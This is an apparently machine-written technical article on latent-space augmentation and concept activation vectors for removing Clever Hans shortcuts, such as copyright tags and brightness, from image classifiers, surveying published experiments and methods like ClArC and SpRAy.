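# Latent-space augmentation for making image classifiers right for the right reasons, and its limits

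## What it means to be right for the right reasons, and why one would intervene inside the network

Latent-space augmentation corrects image classifiers that reach the right answer using an irrelevant feature, such as a watermark or the color cast of a particular scanner. A neural network turns an image into a prediction through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The technique changes these activations rather than the images. It adds, removes or randomizes the trace of the irrelevant feature so that the feature is no longer useful to later layers. A group of Berlin researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how models arrive at their outputs, set out an influential version in 2020, and most work since builds on theirs.

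### A horse classifier that looked for a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers on twenty kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that did well on the horse category, computing how much each region of a photograph contributed to its output. In some horse pictures, the largest contribution came from a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. The classifier no longer detected a horse when the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, but it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow.

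The benchmark score did not reveal this. On horses the classifier had an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks horse pictures above all others) of 80.45%, while a neural network that based its decisions on the horse and rider scored 81.60% on the same test. Over all twenty categories the network led by about 12 points, so horses looked like one of the flawed classifier's stronger categories. Its score was high partly because the tag also appeared on about a fifth of the horse images in the test set, where relying on it helped, as it had in training. The tag cannot explain the whole score, since most horse pictures lacked it, but many of the others came from riding tournaments, where the classifier relied on hurdles and obstacles instead of the horse.

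That classifier was an older kind, a linear model built on hand-designed image features, but neural networks have the same weakness. The network that looked at the horse recognized airplanes partly by the padding added along the image borders to make the pictures square. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, gave high weight to watermarks in classes such as "garbage truck". Larger models still have the problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites work on pathology foundation models, which encode differences between scanners and between laboratories' ways of preparing tissue, and diagnose less accurately as a result.

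The usual name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was found in 1907 to be reading the examiner's body language. A broader term is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three give the right answers on any test set built the same way, so such a test set can't be used to distinguish them. When the researchers varied the positions, the network did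 no better than guessing.

Position was easier to learn than shape, and this is typical. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that neural networks generally learn simple cues, such as background textures, color casts and watermarks, over more complex features that are relevant to the task. They add that the way developers choose between versions of a model makes this worse, because they compare accuracy on a validation set that usually comes from the same pool of images as the training set. If the validation images share the irrelevant cue, developers will tend to choose a version that uses it.

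In this field, an artifact is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the copyright tag. Whether a feature counts as an artifact depends on what people want from the classifier, so it cannot be determined from the training data alone.

### The definition, and a penalty on wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) supplied the phrase and a definition in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct. It is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalize well and "conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". We can test whether the rules generalize by measuring accuracy on suitably chosen new images, but to check whether they conform to expert knowledge, we need some view of what the model responds to.

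Their way of getting such a view is the input gradient, which records how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Their way of acting on it is to have a person mark the pixels that ought not to matter, and to penalize the model during training for being sensitive to them. Suppose there are $N$ images of $D$ pixel values each and $K$ classes. The marks form a table $A$, with $A_{nd}=1$ if pixel value $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

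$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The last sum is the usual penalty that keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ small. The middle sum is new and grows when the predicted log probabilities are sensitive to a marked pixel, with $\lambda_1$ setting its strength. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two sums have similar size, because validation accuracy is a poor guide when the validation images contain the same artifact.

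The researchers tested the penalty on a modified version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which each image had a small gray square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. With the penalty and the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST. The penalty worked well here, but the artifact had sharp edges and the researchers knew exactly where it was because they had added it.

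Outside such experiments, making the marks is laborious because somebody has to outline the artifact, pixel by pixel, in many images. The number of images needed is uncertain. In a toy problem with two equally good rules, Ross and colleagues needed on the order of a thousand marked images to switch the network from one rule to the other, though fifty were enough when every training batch included marked examples. They also acknowledge that $A$ can be hard to specify when single input values, such as pixels, mean little on their own.

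The other difficulty is worse because more labor does not remove it: some artifacts have no outline to mark. If one hospital's scanner produces brighter images than another's, the brightness and the anatomy are both in every pixel, so a person could only mark the whole image. Ross and colleagues note that the penalty then pushes the model toward small gradients everywhere, which may help generalization a little but does not discourage the model from using any particular rule.

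Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *From Hope to Safety*. They trained VGG-16, a widely used image network, to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, and brightened a fifth of the training images in one group. The network classified 78.8% of normal test images correctly, but only 49.8% when every test image was brightened. Further training with the Ross penalty and a mask over the full image left accuracy on brightened images at 49.8%. Further training with latent augmentation raised it to 69.0%, while accuracy on normal images fell by one point. Latent augmentation also outperformed the penalty on two other network types, though its gains were smaller. It raised accuracy on brightened images from 46.3% to 57.4% on one and from 44.3% to 54.2% on the other, compared with 47.9% and 49.6% with the penalty.

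Pixel penalties can still work better when an artifact has a definite place in the picture. The same researchers also studied a hair-color classifier that had learned to treat a shirt collar as a sign that the hair was not blond. On this task, the pixel penalty beat latent augmentation on all three networks, in two cases by more than ten points. The case for intervening inside the network is strongest for artifacts that nobody can outline. Training time is another reason to do so. Dreyer and colleagues found that the pixel penalty lengthened training of VGG-16 by about 73%, while latent augmentation took no longer than ordinary training.

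### Feature extractor, head and directions

To intervene inside a network, one first chooses a layer at which to split it. The layers up to and including that one form the feature extractor, a function $\mathbf a$ that turns an image $\mathbf x$ into a vector of $m$ activations. The remaining layers form the head, a function $\tilde f$ that turns this vector into a prediction, so the whole network is $f(\mathbf x)=\tilde f(\mathbf a(\mathbf x))$. The latent space is the space of all possible activation vectors at the split, and each image corresponds to a point in it. Dreyer and colleagues split the network at the last convolutional layer because they think different concepts are most likely to be separate from one another there.

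A direction in latent space is a vector $\mathbf h$ of the same length $m$. Moving an image's point along it means replacing $\mathbf a(\mathbf x)$ with $\mathbf a(\mathbf x)+\gamma\mathbf h$ for some number $\gamma$. Suppose we brighten many X-rays and compare the activations before and after. If brightening moves every point by roughly the same vector, that vector is a direction for brightness, and adding it to the activations of a normal X-ray imitates brightening the X-ray itself. We can estimate $\mathbf h$ without knowing which pixels are involved, by comparing the activations of images that have the artifact with those of images that don't. This only requires an artifact label for each image, which is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if not.

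The direction $\mathbf h$ also gives a simple measure of how much the classifier relies on the artifact. If the head is linear, its score for a class is $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf a+b$, and adding $\gamma\mathbf h$ to the activations changes that score by $\gamma\,(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h)$. The artifact has no influence on the score if $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h$ is zero, and its influence grows with the magnitude of $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h$. For a head with several layers, the same holds for small steps if the gradient of the output replaces $\mathbf w$.

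### Putting the artifact into every class

Latent augmentation relies on the fact that a feature equally common in all classes doesn't help tell them apart. If only horse pictures carry the tag, the tag is enough to identify a horse, but if it is equally common in every class, the probability of "horse" given the tag is the overall probability of "horse". The method therefore adds the artifact's direction to activations from every class and continues training the head on them. If the tag still raises the head's score for "horse", the head now makes mistakes on cars and cats, and training reduces those mistakes by reducing $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h$.

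Anders and colleagues, whose family of methods is called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), illustrate this with points in a plane. Two classes, A and B, differ only in height, and a simple linear classifier learns a horizontal boundary between them. The researchers then shift some of the A points to the right to represent an artifact, and the boundary tilts. It still classifies every point correctly, so accuracy doesn't change, but horizontal position now affects the classification. Next, they compute the average shift between the normal and altered A points, add it to some of the B points, and resume training, which makes the boundary almost horizontal again.

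One could do the same to the images. Anders and colleagues did this with a watermark, which they cut out of an affected photograph by hand and pasted onto others. This works when the artifact is an object one can copy. Removing an opaque watermark is harder, because the pixels beneath it are gone. Brightness is also easy to edit if one knows the formula, as the X-ray experimenters did because they wrote it, but no one has the formula for a real difference between two scanners. Other researchers change the images more freely. *Exploring Image Classification Robustness and Interpretability with Right for the Right Reasons* (Santos and Zanchettin, 2023) places the object from one picture into surroundings from others, which requires separating object from background and suits only artifacts in the background. Bender and colleagues use a generative model to alter an image until the classifier's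 prediction changes, have a person or a second model check whether the relevant feature really changed, and retrain on the corrected examples. No one has to know the artifact beforehand, but the method needs a good image generator and reliable checks.

The term "latent augmentation" also covers many methods with a different aim. *LatentDR* (Liu, Khose and colleagues, 2023), for example, blends each training image's activations with those of other images in the batch until the class is hard to make out, then restores the class information. This raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 65.7% over five benchmarks that test a classifier on unfamiliar kinds of images. Such methods add variety in the hope of better generalization, but nobody specifies a wrong reason for the classifier to avoid. They may weaken a shortcut by luck, but there is no particular reason to expect it. If one simply mixes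 a tagged horse with an untagged car in the proportion 70 to 30, and mixes the labels likewise, the faded tag still goes with "70% horse", so the association remains intact.

### What has to be true for this to work

Aiming at a named artifact has a price, which is that the method rests on several assumptions:

1. Somebody knows about the artifact. The horse tags sat in a popular benchmark for years before anyone reported them.
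2. Somebody can label it, at least on a sample of images. Delzer and Bender found that labeling by hand is often infeasible, and that an automated alternative struggled with complex features and with data in which few images break the pattern.
3. The artifact corresponds to a single direction. This is an idealization. A black timestamp hardly changes the activations of an already dark photograph, so its effect varies from image to image.
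4. That direction is separate from the useful features. If brightness and bone density share part of a direction, spreading one across all classes blurs the other as well. For a variant that removes the artifact's component outright, Anders and colleagues themselves call this a "strong assumption".
5. Making the artifact uninformative is enough to stop the head from using it.

The last assumption is the least obvious. It held almost perfectly in the plane with two classes. In the X-ray experiment, accuracy on brightened images rose to 69.0%, well short of the 77.8% that the corrected network reached on normal images, so some of the reliance apparently remained. Augmentation changes only the data, so training lowers the head's sensitivity to the artifact only as far as doing so reduces errors. Dreyer and colleagues, who went on to penalize the sensitivity itself, describe the earlier methods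 as "hoping to enforce the right reasons". The question is how far reliance on an artifact falls when the artifact stops being informative, and what else the network loses in the process.

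## Labeling the artifact and estimating its direction

Before retraining, someone has to label which images contain the artifact and use those labels to estimate the artifact's direction in latent space. Retraining can only make the head insensitive to the direction supplied, so if that direction is wrong, the head becomes insensitive to something else and still relies on the artifact. Such errors are hard to notice because a direction well away from the artifact's can still look convincing.

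### Which images contain the artifact

The simplest way to get artifact labels is to look at the images, though sometimes the labels already exist. CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits used to train the hair-color classifier with the collar problem, has yes/no labels for 40 attributes, including neckties. For a feature such as background color or object size, neither value is naturally "present", so Delzer and Bender pick one to be 1. Picking the other would only reverse the sign of the direction.

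Looking works only if one knows what to look for, and ImageNet has a thousand classes and more than a million photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) for this situation. It sorts a classifier's heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output, rather than the images themselves. Two horse photographs with the same copyright tag may have little else in common, but if the classifier relies on the tag, both heatmaps have a bright spot in the same corner. The procedure is as follows:

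1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and works backward through the layers. At each step it divides the share $R_j$ of neuron $j$ among the neurons $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$, so that $R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$. The shares of all the pixels add up to the output.
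2. Shrink the heatmaps to one common size, which makes them faster and statistically easier to compare.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering to the links. This means computing the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links and using them as coordinates for the heatmaps. Heatmaps that link mostly to one another end up close together.
4. Look at the eigenvalues of the same matrix. A large jump from one to the next indicates well-separated clusters.
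5. Inspect the clusters and decide whether any of them reflects an artifact. If so, its members get the artifact label 1 and the other images of the class get 0.

On the horse photographs, SpRAy produced four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones. The tag probably split into two clusters because resizing the heatmaps to the same shape put it in different places for upright and wide photographs, so a person still had to recognize it as one artifact. SpRAy also revealed that border padding helped a neural network recognize airplanes, which the researchers had missed when they went through heatmaps from all twenty categories by hand.

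Searching for odd images directly in latent space is simpler than using heatmaps, but it can miss an artifact. Anders and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after adding a patch of 3 × 3 pixels to a quarter of the airplane pictures. They scored each airplane by how far its activations lay from the average along the direction of greatest variation. These scores identified the patched pictures hardly better than chance. The same method worked perfectly on a deliberate backdoor, for which the researchers patched pictures from all classes and relabeled them as airplanes. A frog labeled as an airplane is easier to detect because its activations differ from those of real airplanes, while a patched airplane still has the activations of an airplane.

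Anders and colleagues also adapted SpRAy to datasets with too many classes to inspect one by one. They measured how far apart a class's clusters lie relative to the spread within them, averaged this over several ways of clustering, and ranked the classes by the result. To check the ranking on ImageNet, they examined the 20 highest classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. The highest scores strongly indicated an artifact, but the others were close to uninformative, and even a very low score did not guarantee that a class was free of artifacts. Distinct clusters don't always reflect artifacts either. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the third contained the artifact, bare male torsos.

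A test with known artifacts shows how much SpRAy can miss. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In each version, they gave a distinctive color to 20% of the images of one digit and left everything else white. They trained a small network on each version and then colored all of the validation images. A network that had learned the color would tend to assign every digit to the affected class. They then ran SpRAy on that class and split its heatmaps into two clusters.

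For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell from 98 to 99% on clean images to below 30% on colored ones, and the colored and white images separated clearly. For 2 and 4, the network had barely learned the color, if at all, and no clear split appeared, which is the desired result. The result for 8 is worrying because the network often mistook colored digits for 8s, so it had learned the artifact, but the separability score was close to zero and SpRAy did not reveal the problem. Images of the digit 1 formed clear clusters even though the color misled the network comparatively little.

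SpRAy therefore missed a learned artifact under easy conditions, with a single solid color on a fifth of the class. It also struggled in Delzer and Bender's tests with scarce data, and this hindered the corrections that depend on its labels. But Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except labeling by hand.

### From labels to a vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in latent space meant to represent one concept. To find it, one trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, or hyperplane. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the images with the concept, and its entries are the classifier's weights.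 Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from both groups, but ridge, lasso and logistic regression also work. The concept can be chosen after the network is trained, because a set of examples is enough to specify it.

In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a map of activations, one for every position in the image. Dreyer and colleagues keep only the largest value in each map. The activation vector records how strongly each filter responded but not where, so a tag in the left corner and a tag in the right corner are represented the same way.

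The signal-CAV, also called a pattern-CAV, comes from running the regression in the opposite direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, which appeared in revised form at a 2025 conference, took the idea from brain imaging, where researchers had noticed that the weights of a linear classifier reflect noise as well as signal. Instead of predicting the artifact label $t$ from the activations, one predicts each activation from the label. The slope of the best-fitting line for neuron $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i,t)/\mathrm{var}(t)$, and the slopes of all the neurons together form the vector

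$$\mathbf h^{\text{signal}}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\mathbf a,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} .$$

With yes/no labels, this is the difference between the mean activations with and without the artifact, $\bar{\mathbf a}_1$ and $\bar{\mathbf a}_0$. If a share $p$ of the images has the artifact, then $\mathrm{var}(t)=p(1-p)$ and $\mathrm{cov}(\mathbf a,t)=p(1-p)(\bar{\mathbf a}_1-\bar{\mathbf a}_0)$. Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves $\bar{\mathbf a}_1-\bar{\mathbf a}_0$. Anders and colleagues used the same quantity in their example with points in a plane, but switched to an SVM for the latent spaces of real networks.

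Random labeling errors shrink the difference of averages but don't change its direction. If 10% of the images marked "present" lack the artifact and 5% of those marked "absent" have it, the difference is 0.85 times the true shift. Systematic errors do more harm because they can change the direction. For example, if the labels cover only the tags in upright photographs, the vector also includes whatever else distinguishes upright photographs from wide ones.

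### Why a good classifier points the wrong way

Consider a latent space with only two neurons,

$$a_1=t+n,\qquad a_2=n,$$

where $n$ is noise that is independent of the artifact label $t$. "Noise" here means anything unrelated to the artifact, including features that are useful for the task. The artifact raises $a_1$ by 1 and leaves $a_2$ alone, so its true direction is $(1,0)$.

A classifier that predicts $t$ from $a_1$ alone makes mistakes because of the noise. But $a_2$ is exactly that noise, so subtracting it gives $a_1-a_2=t$, and the best classifier direction is $(1,-1)$. Its cosine with the true direction is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, or an angle of 45 degrees. The second neuron gets as much weight as the first even though the artifact never affects it. The signal-CAV avoids this because $\mathrm{cov}(a_1,t)=\mathrm{var}(t)$ and $\mathrm{cov}(a_2,t)=0$, which gives the true direction,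 $(1,0)$. The classifier's error can be larger than 45 degrees. If the second neuron carried the noise at half strength, the perfect classifier would be $(1,-2)$, with a cosine of only 0.45.

The wrong vector gives a wrong measure of how much the head relies on the artifact. A linear head's reliance on a direction $\mathbf h$ is $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h$. A head with weights $(1,1)$ responds to the artifact, because $(1,1)\cdot(1,0)=1$. But its reliance along the classifier's vector is $(1,1)\cdot(1,-1)=0$, so it would seem to need no correction. A head with weights $(0,1)$ doesn't respond to the artifact but would seem to rely on it, because $(0,1)\cdot(1,-1)=-1$.

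Pahde and colleagues prove a more general version. They let the shared noise point in any direction $(\sin\tau,\cos\tau)$ and add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each neuron. Among all vectors of the form $(1,w_2)$, the one with the least noise along it has

$$w_2=-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}.$$

With $\tau=45°$ and no independent noise, this gives $-1$, as in the example. The value is zero, and the classifier is correct, only if the shared noise is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the artifact's direction. They then prove that logistic regression favors the tilted vector over the true one, and that an SVM does too if the sample is large enough.

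Differences in scale between neurons also distort the classifier's direction. If one neuron's activations become ten times larger, the artifact's effect on that neuron also becomes ten times larger, but logistic regression needs only a tenth of the weight there to make the same predictions. Suppose the true direction and the classifier's both start as $(1,1)$. After the change they are $(10,1)$ and $(0.1,1)$, and their cosine is about 0.2. Rescaling the activations beforehand helps, though people often skip it. In tests by Pahde and colleagues on skin photographs and X-rays, rescaling improved classifier-based CAVs, but they remained worse than signal-CAVs. Classifier-based CAVs also depend on the strength of the penalty on large weights, a setting that signal-CAVs don't have.

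### Comparing images of the same class

The signal-CAV cancels out whatever is independent of the artifact label, but this does not include the class, because an artifact by definition predicts the class. Suppose half of a collection shows horses, a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, and no other pictures do. Let $\mathbf h$ be the shift that the tag causes and $\mathbf c$ the difference between an average untagged horse picture and an average picture of something else. All of the tagged pictures and 44% of the untagged ones show horses. The difference between the tagged and untagged averages over the whole collection is therefore $\mathbf h+0.56\,\mathbf c$, a mixture of tag and horse. Training the head to be insensitive to this vector would also make it insensitive to horses. A classifier-based CAV has the same problem, since anything typical of horses helps separate the tagged pictures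 from the untagged ones.

Within the horse class, $\mathbf c$ drops out. Dreyer and colleagues therefore compute every CAV from the affected class alone: melanomas for the skin photographs, ages 92 to 137 months for the hand X-rays, and blond people for the portraits. This leaves fewer images to average over. In the skin data, only 8 to 12.5% of the melanoma pictures had the artifact. Using one class also assumes that the artifact shifts the other classes by about the same vector, because augmentation will add that vector to them too.

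### Measuring the alignment

If one can insert the artifact into an image, one can measure its true direction. Dreyer and colleagues added the artifact to clean images and subtracted each original image's activations from those of its altered version. If $\overline{\Delta\mathbf a}$ is the average of these differences, a CAV $\mathbf h$ has an overall alignment equal to its cosine with that average:

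$$\bar s=\frac{\mathbf h\cdot\overline{\Delta\mathbf a}}{\|\mathbf h\|\,\|\overline{\Delta\mathbf a}\|}.$$

They used three artifacts: the brightened X-rays, a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, and an almost invisible text message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values of skin photographs. On VGG-16, signal-CAVs had overall alignments above 90%, while CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression stayed below 60%. This puts signal-CAVs less than 26 degrees from the true direction and the other CAVs more than 53 degrees from it. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, two other common image networks, showed a similar pattern.

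Alignment with the change in a single image was lower for every kind of CAV, though it was often twice as high for signal-CAVs as for the others. Some images, such as X-rays that were already bright, hardly change when the artifact is added. The experiment also favors signal-CAVs, because its artifacts were probably less correlated with other features within the class than real artifacts usually are. The researchers inserted the artifacts themselves, presumably without regard to what else the images showed.

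Before this test, the usual check on a CAV was a heatmap of which pixels contribute to $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf h$, the activation along the CAV. For all three inserted artifacts, these heatmaps highlighted the right features whichever method had produced the CAV, and the researchers saw no difference between well-aligned and poorly aligned vectors. The ridge and SVM heatmaps also highlighted unrelated background, but only for the collars in CelebA. The two-neuron example helps explain why a poorly aligned vector can pass this check. Activation along $(1,-1)$ rises when the artifact appears, even though the vector is 45 degrees off, so a heatmap can still find the artifact. Heatmaps can therefore give a reason to reject a CAV, but they are only weak evidence that it is well aligned.

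Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They used the brightened X-rays, skin photographs with a timestamp on 1% of the melanomas, and FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. They defined each of ten bird classes by a single body part, such as the wing or beak, and varied the other parts at random. Signal-CAVs aligned better with the true direction at every layer on all three datasets. SVMs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what they optimize. A network has to use the defining part to classify the birds correctly, so the team could also check what the vectors reveal about a classifier. The sensitivity of VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 to that part had the same sign for every bird in a class when measured along signal-CAVs, but not when measured along classifier-based CAVs. The 2025 conference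 version extends the experiments to two more types of network, ReXNet and a vision transformer.

Better alignment usually led to better corrections. Pahde and colleagues corrected networks with RR-ClArC, the variant that penalizes the head's sensitivity along the CAV, and tried five kinds of CAV. The table shows accuracy when every test image has the artifact (biased) and when none does (clean). The bandages are a real artifact in the skin photographs.

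| Network and artifact | Biased: uncorrected | Biased: best classifier-based CAV | Biased: signal-CAV | Clean: uncorrected | Clean: signal-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% | 84% | 76% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% | 76% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, bandage | 79% | 79% | 79% | 84% | 83% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 74% |
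| EfficientNet-B0, bandage | 82% | 82% | 79% | 87% | 84% |

Signal-CAVs gave the best biased accuracy in three of these six cases, tied in one and lost in two. Part of the gain came with lower accuracy on clean images, most visibly for ResNet-18 with the timestamp. The bandage results are weak evidence for or against signal-CAVs, since the bandages barely affected these two networks even before correction. They did affect VGG-16, whose heatmaps assigned 51% of the relevance to the bandage before correction. Correcting along classifier-based CAVs reduced this share to between 43% and 50%, and correcting along the signal-CAV reduced it to 31%. For the timestamp, the share fell from 62% to between 54% and 60% with classifier-based CAVs, and to 26% with the signal-CAV.

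Classifier-based CAVs remain the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present in an image, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for this. Correcting a network instead requires the direction in which the artifact moves the activations.

The alignment test requires inserting the artifact into clean images, which is easy for a timestamp or a known change in brightness. To insert the bandages, Pahde and colleagues had to cut them out of affected photographs with automatically estimated masks, which they warn is error-prone. For artifacts that nobody can reproduce, such as a difference between scanners, the alignment of a CAV usually remains unknown.

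### Features that accompany the artifact

Comparing images of the same class removes the class from the vector, but not other features that often occur with the artifact within that class. If the blond people with collars are mostly men, a collar direction computed from blond portraits also contains some of the difference between men and women. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined this problem in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), using signal-CAVs for all 40 CelebA attributes. Attributes that often occur together, such as smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, had CAVs that pointed in similar directions. Adding the necktie CAV to an image generator's internal representation gave the people in the pictures mustaches and eyeglasses as well as neckties.

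Their remedy is to compute all the CAVs together and penalize overlap between them. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the $n$ CAVs, scaled to length 1, then $CC^\top$ contains the cosine of every pair. The CAVs minimize

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\|CC^\top-I_n\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the regression error that defines the signal-CAV, $I_n$ is the identity matrix, and the last term adds up the squares of all the entries in which the two matrices differ. With $\alpha=0$ this gives ordinary signal-CAVs. A very large $\alpha$ gives vectors that are perpendicular but otherwise arbitrary. A further weight allows a stronger penalty for chosen pairs, such as an artifact and the feature that accompanies it.

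On CelebA and on birds with correlated beaks and tails, the CAVs became almost perpendicular to each other and still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". Erogullari and colleagues use separation as a proxy for whether a CAV points in the right direction. This is doubtful, because SVMs separate better than signal-CAVs even though their directions are further from the true one.

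Their experiment with a planted artifact is stronger evidence. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, then added a white box to 50% of the timestamped images and 10% of the rest. If the two shifts add up, the signal-CAV for the timestamp contains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the box's shift. The researchers corrected a VGG-16 with P-ClArC, which sets the component along the CAV to its artifact-free value at test time. Because the ordinary signal-CAV was entangled with the box, correcting along it improved accuracy on timestamped images only slightly and sharply reduced accuracy on clean images. With the perpendicular version, the network did well on both.

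This approach needs labels for the accompanying feature, so someone must have noticed the box as well as the timestamp. It also favors perpendicular vectors whether or not the network represents the concepts that way. A beard and a mustache may well raise some of the same activations. If so, their true directions overlap, and perpendicular CAVs must miss at least one of them. When the box is labeled and there are enough images, one could instead compare only images that all have the box or all lack it, just as one compares only images of the same class.

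### Choosing the layer

All of these vectors depend on where one splits the network. Anders and colleagues ran SpRAy on heatmaps for the input and several layers of VGG-16, and found that the depth at which clusters separate best varies by class. Clusters separated best at the input for "laptop", where the artifact was the same digitally rendered laptop on a white background, and for "mountain bike", where it was a gray border with a watermark. Both artifacts are simple. For "swimming trunks", with its male torsos, separation peaked at layer 4. When they retrained the network against four artifacts at the input, layer 4 and layer 10, correction worked best at the input for a jigsaw pattern and at layer 10 for mannequin heads. They conclude that the more complex the artifact, the deeper the best layer tends to be.

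This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of classes, and the researchers judged complexity by eye. The separability score responds to any distinct cluster, and for "swimming trunks" the two clusters that contributed most to the peak were not artifacts. In the retraining test, the researchers simulated the artifact by adding the same CAV they had trained against, so a CAV for the wrong concept could have scored just as well. This was a concern because heatmaps showed that the correction never fully reached one artifact, a colored pattern on ocarinas.

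Other researchers split the network late. Dreyer and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer, and Pahde and colleagues split VGG-16 after the 11th or 12th of its 13 convolutional layers. The layers up to the split have to stay frozen during retraining, because otherwise the artifact's direction would move while the head was learning to ignore it. A late split therefore leaves fewer layers that can learn to use features other than the artifact. An early split leaves more of the network free to adapt, but a complex artifact may not yet correspond to any single direction there. The choice of layer can also change what the direction represents. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers.

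Dreyer and colleagues call the choice of layer an open question. If one can insert the artifact into clean images, it makes sense to measure alignment at several layers before choosing one. Otherwise, the only way to compare layers is to correct the network at each one and see which version does best on images that break the usual link between artifact and class. A dataset with a strong artifact has few such images.

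## Adding the artifact to the activations and retraining the head

Anders and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the network once a layer and a direction have been chosen. Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to the activations while the head is trained further, so that the head learns to ignore it. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the artifact from the activations whenever the network classifies an image, and often needs no further training. Both methods use the same formula and differ only in one reference point, but they leave the network in quite different states.

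### The A-ClArC procedure

1. Take the class in which the artifact occurs and divide its images by artifact label. Run both groups through the feature extractor and store their activations at the chosen layer, $l$.
2. Fit the artifact model. This means computing a CAV from the two groups and averaging the activations of the artifact images to get a reference point, $\mathbf z$.
3. Insert the artifact model into the network as an extra module between layer $l$ and layer $l+1$. The module receives an activation vector $\mathbf a$. With probability $p$ it replaces this with $h(\mathbf a)$, a version that has the artifact at its typical strength. Otherwise it passes $\mathbf a$ on unchanged.
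4. Freeze all layers up to and including $l$.
5. Resume training the layers after the module, with the usual loss and the original class labels. A picture of a car keeps the label "car" even when the module has added a horse tag to its activations.
6. Remove the module. The corrected network has the same layers as the original one, with new weights in the head.

If $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $y$ the correct class, the head minimizes the average over the training images of

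$$(1-p)\,\ell\big(\tilde f(\mathbf a),y\big)+p\,\ell\big(\tilde f(h(\mathbf a)),y\big).$$

This expression only requires the head to give the same correct answer with and without the artifact. It has no explicit term for the head's sensitivity to the artifact.

Retraining is usually brief. Dreyer and colleagues gave each network ten passes through the training data. For VGG-16, they used a learning rate of 0.0001, a fiftieth of the original training rate.

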